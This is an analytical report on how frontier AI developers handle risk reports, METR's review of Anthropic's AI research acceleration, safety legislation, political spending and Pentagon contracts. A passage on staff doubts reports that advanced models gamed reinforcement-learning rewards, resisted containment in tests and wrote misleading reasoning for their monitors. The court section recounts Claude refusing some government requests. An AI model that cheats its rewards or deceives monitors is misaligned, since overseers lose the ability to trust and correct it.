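Anthropic's risk reports cover the danger of AI that automates AI research, and METR has checked several of them. METR (2026) first reviewed that part of the February report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. The report relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as negative. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

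From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data over eleven weeks. METR took no payment. It did not try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

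Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions.

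When METR included models from all developers, it got a figure of only 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later improvement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) also notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which could have the same effect.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The difference between 12 and 2 is plausible, because an experiment set up in an afternoon may still have to wait for computers and may turn out to be useless.

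These numbers matter because Anthropic's policy requires extra precautions once AI progress doubles in speed. Its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

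METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. The public statement was defensible as a best guess, but it left out Anthropic's own doubt about the point that determined whether the company had to take further precautions.

METR published its findings on November 5, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not carry out the study, wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Zinner quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's share prospectus, which said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the amendment of November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, judging by expected future models. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so Anthropic had a stronger reason to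 be candid there than in its risk report.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's stated reason is consistent with its concern about a race, but the redactions also protect its lead over competitors.

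Anthropic allowed an outsider to publish conclusions that embarrassed it. There is no comparable finding about OpenAI, but the evaluators embedded there began work only in November, so its absence is not a sign that OpenAI's reports are more accurate.

### Doubts among staff

Later that month, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or even impossible to contain in some tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

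The sources gave two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for high scores, so a more capable model can get better at getting them by cheating. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes down, but the most advanced models show less of it, and some have written misleading accounts of their reasoning for their monitors.

The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people could be a small minority at companies with thousands of employees. They may also be more worried than their colleagues, since worried staff have more reason to talk to a journalist. But employees often own shares that could lose value if releases stopped, so those who want a halt are arguing against their own financial interests. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

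OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, citing a delay in training a recent model. Mills does not describe a release that broke either company's framework, so the report is better evidence of how hard future promises will be to keep than of whether the companies have broken earlier ones.

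### What outsiders cannot check

Nobody outside a developer can routinely see which models its staff are already using. One of the most useful facts in METR's study was when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, but companies rarely publish such dates. Outsiders also can't confirm how well a company protects its models' weights, how much computing power it gives to safety research, or whether it has reported every serious incident.

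Outside reviews are often less independent than they look. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But a veto is a problem even when a company doesn't use it, because the public might never hear of a blocked review.

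Reviews can also appear too late to be of much use. METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, the date of the model's safety report, but its observations dated from September 23. METR thought the model was unlikely to fully automate AI research, but referred readers to a broader assessment it had already published, which drew on much more internal information.

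Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the unredacted evidence from Anthropic. Lawmakers could then examine it in private, without giving it to the competitors Anthropic says it is worried about.

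## How do the developers act on legislation and elections?

Anthropic has supported most of the major AI safety bills since 2024. OpenAI has tended to resist state bills until legislators narrowed them, and Meta has opposed regulation most openly. Google and Microsoft have said less in public about individual bills. In the table, "unclear" means the company has no well-documented position of its own.

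| Law or bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Microsoft | xAI or Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Sought changes, then cautiously in favour | Against | Against | Against | Unclear | Musk in favour |
| California SB 53 (2025) | In favour | Sought a way round it, then welcomed it | Unclear | Against, then welcomed it | Unclear | Unclear |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Had doubts, then welcomed it | Welcomed the final version | Unclear | Against, through an industry group | Unclear | Unclear |
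| EU code of practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed | Signed one chapter of three |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Against | Wanted relief from state laws | Reportedly in favour | Reportedly in favour | Reportedly in favour | Unclear |
| Massachusetts evaluator bill (2026) | In favour | Against | Against | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Unclear | In favour of parts | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
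| FRONTIER (revised), MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts (December 2026) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a disaster.

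Anthropic asked for major changes to California's SB 1047 in July 2024. It objected to a planned state agency for frontier models and to penalties for poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted much of this, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Two years later, Anthropic asked Congress for an agency that could block a dangerous model before it did harm, a stronger version of what it had persuaded California to drop. Anthropic's explanation is that the dangers were much less clear in 2024.

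OpenAI opposed even the amended bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. In 2023, Altman had asked the US Senate for a federal licensing agency, so the preference for federal rules was not new. But no comparable bill was close to passing in Congress. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, both former OpenAI employees, complained that Altman had called for regulation and then opposed it when legislators proposed it.

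Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and Meta was especially concerned about its effect on open-weight models. Musk called it a "tough call" but said California should probably pass the bill, although it would have covered xAI. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how risky their uses were.

### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

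Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which left out the audits and the special liability rules. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on each new frontier model. Developers must also tell the state about serious safety incidents, and they may not punish whistleblowers.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. The company already published most of what the law requires, so it had little to change. In August 2025, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. OpenAI could then have satisfied California largely through promises it had made elsewhere. Meta lobbied against the bill, according to press reports. OpenAI and Meta both welcomed the law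 once Newsom had signed it.

In August 2025, while the legislature was still considering SB 53, OpenAI also subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its court fight with Musk. One subpoena went to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode who had worked on the bill. Calvin said that OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators. Kwon replied that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding Encode, which had taken Musk's side on OpenAI's restructuring. That was a fair question to ask in the lawsuit, but messages about a state safety bill had little to do with it. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, publicly criticised the company over the subpoenas.

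New York's RAISE Act was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53 before signing it in December. It now requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it sets up an oversight office.

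Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had worried that the original bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. The AI Alliance, an industry and university group that Meta helped found, paid for advertisements against it. OpenAI and Anthropic both praised the final law and asked Congress to pass a national one.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act already binds companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models and calls for developers to assess and reduce severe risks.

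Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called other parts "detrimental to innovation". Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the original signatories.

Signing the EU's code of practice is weak evidence that a company supports the rules, because the AI Act applies whether or not it signs, and signatories can expect an easier relationship with the regulator. Google signed while warning that the rules could slow Europe's use of AI. Mistral also signed, although its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had shortly before joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to postpone parts of the act for two years. Meta's refusal is stronger evidence of its views, since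 it gave up the easier relationship and still has to obey the law.

### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep the ban. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House for narrower relief from state rules, for developers that worked voluntarily with the federal government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the ban "far too blunt" in the New York Times and proposed a national transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

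Supporters of pre-emption tried again that autumn to attach it to the annual defence bill, but failed. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The next attempt at pre-emption offered safety rules in exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would override state laws on AI development for three years and create federal requirements for frontier developers. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support pre-emption. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had helped persuade her. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Axios' *What's inside the House draft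 bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was wary of strict requirements on companies.

In July the two sponsors introduced the part on frontier AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules. By December, Trahan had revised the bill and Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) notes that none of the three main federal proposals now overrides stronger state laws, and calls this a remarkable shift. Anthropic had asked in June for stronger state laws to be left in place. The revised bill is a partial defeat for OpenAI, which wants state laws to lead to a single national system.

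### The Massachusetts bill

Anthropic and its two main competitors have split most clearly in Massachusetts. In July 2026 the state Senate passed an economic development bill that would require leading developers to undergo independent reviews of their models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. The evaluators would publish their findings and could look beyond the developer's own safety rules. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that no other state requires this, but that Massachusetts could not use the findings to stop AI development.

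Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI said the proposal's evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks legislators feared. OpenAI would prefer states to copy Illinois, where an outside auditor checks once a year whether a developer follows its own guidelines and makes the disclosures the law requires. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. Google also opposed Anthropic's position, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

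Pielemeier and colleagues found that OpenAI's policy agenda lists independent audits among three things every state law should require, so the disagreement is over what the auditor may judge. An Illinois auditor can pass a developer that faithfully follows a weak safety policy, whereas a Massachusetts evaluator could still say that the model is dangerous. Fowler has a point about the burden on developers, since a serious evaluation every four months would take up staff time and several states could each require a different one. But the evaluator's finding cannot halt development, so it seems unlikely to delay a cybersecurity model for long unless the company chooses to wait for it.

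Anthropic would find the bill easier to comply with than most developers would, because it already writes a risk report every three to six months and has given outside evaluators more access than OpenAI has. Its support still matters, because a law would prevent it from dropping those practices later, as it dropped its pledge to pause.

The bill may never become law. Mendelsohn (2026) explains in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the state House voted 148 to 2 for a version with no rules for frontier AI. Negotiators from the two chambers began trying to reconcile the versions on July 30 and still had not agreed by December 3. The bill will die unless the legislature passes an agreed text by January 5.

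### The three federal bills

All three proposals before Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing.

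The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, goes further. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI, the government's testing centre, could limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities. However, Hashim and colleagues note that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to take effect.

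Only OpenAI has a well-documented position on any of these bills, and it concerns the July version of FRONTIER. At a meeting with lawmakers in September, Lehane supported the bill's requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outsiders to assess developers' work. Lehane endorsed only parts of the July bill, so his remarks don't commit OpenAI to the revised one. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, also found that OpenAI was the developer most supportive of separate talks in the Senate Commerce Committee.

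No major developer is known to have endorsed or opposed MONITOR or SAFE, both of which appeared around the start of December, but earlier statements suggest where some might stand. Anthropic and Microsoft have both proposed giving a regulator the power to stop a release. Altman told the Senate in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead, but he had recommended licensing two years earlier. He would have to choose between these positions to take a stand on MONITOR. SAFE could make the whole industry follow the same pace. Meta's Zuckerberg opposes that, though he does not oppose independent evaluation, according to *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다* (정, 2026), a Korean news report.

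On November 30, Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for limits on frontier development that would apply to everyone. SAFE would allow CAISI to impose some, so the bill will be a particularly good test of whether the two companies support such limits in practice.

The White House has acted on audits without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

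### Federal lobbying

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million lobbying the US federal government, about twice as much as a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, about three times as much, according to Financial Times figures that 정 reports.

OpenAI and Anthropic still spend much less on lobbying than the older companies. In 2024, Meta disclosed about $24.4 million, and Google and Microsoft each disclosed roughly $10 million to $15 million, compared with $1.76 million for OpenAI and $720,000 for Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent at less than half Meta's 2024 rate.

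These totals are weak evidence of what a company wants. Meta, Google and Microsoft also lobby on competition law, privacy, taxes and government contracts, and a disclosure may name a bill without stating whether the company supported or opposed it. The totals also exclude lobbying in the states, where developers have fought over most of the AI safety laws. The growth in spending is more informative. Anthropic, the company that most often asks for regulation, was spending almost ten times as fast in early 2026 as in 2024, so its ability to shape that regulation is growing rapidly.

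### Rival election groups

Two rival networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates they support. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, is run by two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. Each network has one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. Meta set up its own super PACs, which focus on state elections.

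| Group | Money from a developer | Personal gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | None known | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, among the largest donors |
| Meta's committees | About $65 million planned by Meta, according to press reports | None known |
| Public First | $20 million from Anthropic | $1 million from Dario Amodei |

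Company spending is better evidence of a company's outlook than an executive's personal gift. Anthropic and Meta both chose to spend company money on political influence. Anthropic has said that Public First Action may not use the company's $20 million donation for election advertisements. That restriction is weaker than it seems, because a donation that covers a group's other work frees up money for advertisements.

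Brockman's gifts are his own, but he is OpenAI's president, and Andreessen and Horowitz's firm has invested in OpenAI. His giving is somewhat at odds with the company's public positions. Leading the Future's most expensive campaign was against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, which OpenAI had welcomed when Hochul signed it. In November Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence, after helping to fund a network that campaigns for light regulation. He may want strict national rules and no state ones, but a super PAC that attacks legislators for writing safety laws seems unlikely to help him get them. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports Trump.

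Leading the Future's spending is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### The 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, who had written an AI law, and Public First spent between $13 million and $15 million supporting him, depending on the count. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future may still have warned other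 legislators that writing such a law could hurt them politically, though Bores told The Intercept that the money had mainly drawn attention to AI.

In the general election, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan reports that most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although it had backed losing Republicans too.

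The networks' other results are a weak test of their electoral influence. The Intercept found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won without help. White (2026) calculated in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that AI and cryptocurrency groups together had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by November 4. But cryptocurrency groups accounted for about $170 million of the combined $250 million (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*), so the combined record mostly reflects their failures.

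It was also a very bad year for Republicans in general. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But someone can vote against a data centre because of electricity bills or noise and have no opinion on whether the government should license frontier models.

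Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Some of it may have had less visible benefits. Public First spent nearly $1 million to support Celeste Maloy, the Utah congresswoman who became the SAFE AI Act's only Republican sponsor. That does not show that the money bought her support, because Stewart, the group's co-founder, held her seat before her and once employed her, so the network probably knew her views when it chose to back her.

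The state election results may affect developers sooner than the new Congress does. Democrats gained six governorships, giving them 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress. If states do, developers will face more of the separate state laws that OpenAI and Leading the Future have been trying to avoid. Meanwhile, several incoming committee chairs in Congress have promised to investigate AI companies and will have the power to subpoena their documents.

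## How do the developers deal with armed forces and security agencies?

Military contracts show what developers will let governments do with their models. All the leading American developers have offered their models to the armed forces, so they differ mainly in which uses they refuse and how much they are willing to lose by refusing. In 2026 Anthropic refused two uses, and the Trump administration responded by trying to shut it out of government work.

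### How earlier restrictions ended

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract. It also pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, though it said it would keep working with the armed forces in other areas.

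Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who had reportedly obtained a promise against military use when he sold DeepMind to Google, co-wrote the announcement. It argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, but it still forbade using its models to develop weapons or harm others. That December it agreed to work with Anduril, an American defence company, on defences against drones.

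Meta's rules for Llama also banned military use until November 2024, when Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. Days earlier, journalists had reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early Llama model for military purposes. Because Llama's weights were public, the ban depended mostly on users choosing to follow it.

The Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in the summer of 2025. They were worth up to $200 million each, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026).

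### What Anthropic accepted and what it refused

Anthropic was not a reluctant military supplier. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, adds operational planning to the list. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.)

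Anthropic's terms always ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei opposes mass surveillance on the basis of democratic values. He writes that under current law, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a powerful AI could combine them into a full picture of every American's life. He thinks such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with what AI can do.

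Amodei objects to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, mainly because he considers today's AI too unreliable. He calls the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to defending democracy, and says that even fully autonomous ones may prove critical. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make fully autonomous weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. The restriction on these weapons could therefore disappear as models improve and the armed forces develop proper oversight, whereas better models would strengthen Amodei's objection to mass surveillance.

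Neither restriction gave Anthropic much practical control. The court found that both existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

### How a contract dispute became a blacklisting

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

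Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said he would otherwise declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

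The Pentagon denied wanting either use that Anthropic had ruled out. According to DW, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. But Parnell and Amodei may have meant different things by surveillance, since Amodei was most worried about methods that are currently legal. The Pentagon also objected in principle to a supplier limiting lawful military operations, whether or not it planned to carry them out.

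On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those that relied on it six months to transition. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3. The next morning, Hegseth's under secretary, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

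Hegseth's announcement was much broader than the position the government later defended in court. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists several concessions by government lawyers, including that defence contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

Anthropic stood to lose far more than its $200 million agreement. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company gave the court evidence that it could face cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Anthropic also gained customers. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that after OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, ChatGPT uninstalls rose sharply and Claude became the most downloaded app in the United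 States for a while. Anthropic could not have counted on that when it refused, so its refusal is some of the best evidence that any developer believes what it says.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two laws. The federal district court in California first blocked the measures temporarily in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand, and had broken the law on supply-chain risks.

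Lin thought the government's behaviour showed that it did not fear sabotage. Days before the blacklisting, it had threatened to compel Anthropic's services. It kept negotiating afterwards and later discussed working with the company on its Mythos model. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access a model after delivering it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so the remaining difference was its distrust of Anthropic.

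The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that handles challenges under the second law, had refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. On September 25 it upheld the designation two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A recent dispute over an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on regulation.

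Both rulings can stand because the two laws define the risk differently. The law Lin applied refers to sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law before the appeals court covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. An American company with no hostile intent fits the second definition more easily.

The courts also viewed the same events differently. Lin examined a case in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem. The dispute over the military operation began when an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned Claude's role in it, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company had no objection.

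Katsas is right that training can make a model refuse an order even when its developer can no longer access it. Testing before deployment will catch some refusals but not all. But every developer trains restrictions into its models, so this is a reason to test them all, not to single out one supplier. Lin's account better explains why the government punished Anthropic so broadly. The appeals ruling is more persuasive on the narrower question of whether the Pentagon may refuse to depend on a supplier whose terms it finds unacceptable.

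Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

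### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified work within a day of Anthropic's blacklisting, and published extracts from its contract. Most of what is known about Google's contract comes from press reports. xAI's terms are not public.

| Term | Anthropic, before the dispute | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Most military and intelligence work | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | Similar to OpenAI's, according to Fortune |
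| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance | Reportedly no mass surveillance without suitable human oversight | Not public |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | Reportedly none without suitable human oversight | Not public |
| Control of safety filters | None that Anthropic could operate after delivery | OpenAI | Google must reportedly adjust them on request | Not public |

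OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two red lines as Anthropic, and adds a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. But the contract is weaker than the red line on weapons. It forbids the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these required human control in some situation, the clause would not forbid the use.

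OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so that later changes would not loosen it. But in the published extract, only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a date, and that directive appears in a sentence about testing. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, point out that the contract allows all lawful purposes "consistent with applicable law". A government lawyer could plausibly read "applicable" as whatever law applies at the time.

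OpenAI strengthened the surveillance terms after announcing the deal. On March 2 it added a ban on deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, which addresses the example Amodei had used. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. But the ban covers only intentional surveillance, and Anthropic had also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

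OpenAI relies more on technical control than Anthropic did. Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and it operates and updates the safety filters itself. Its engineers with security clearances help the government use the system. OpenAI argues that these measures protect its red lines better than a usage policy can. The California court's finding that Anthropic could neither see nor stop forbidden uses supports that argument.

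These arrangements also undermine the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. If the danger is that a supplier could interfere with a military operation, OpenAI seems more able to do so, because it can change its filters while the Pentagon is using the models. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" when he wrote to his staff on February 27, but he had just lost the business to OpenAI and was not impartial.

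Google's agreement followed in April. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that, under its terms, the AI should not be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But the contract reportedly gives Google no right "to control or veto" what the government does. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) calls the terms more permissive than OpenAI's, because Google agreed to change its safety settings at the government's request.

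Google still refuses some military work. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. Google gave up only one project by withdrawing, but it could have lost the whole contract for Gemini if it had restricted how the armed forces use the model.

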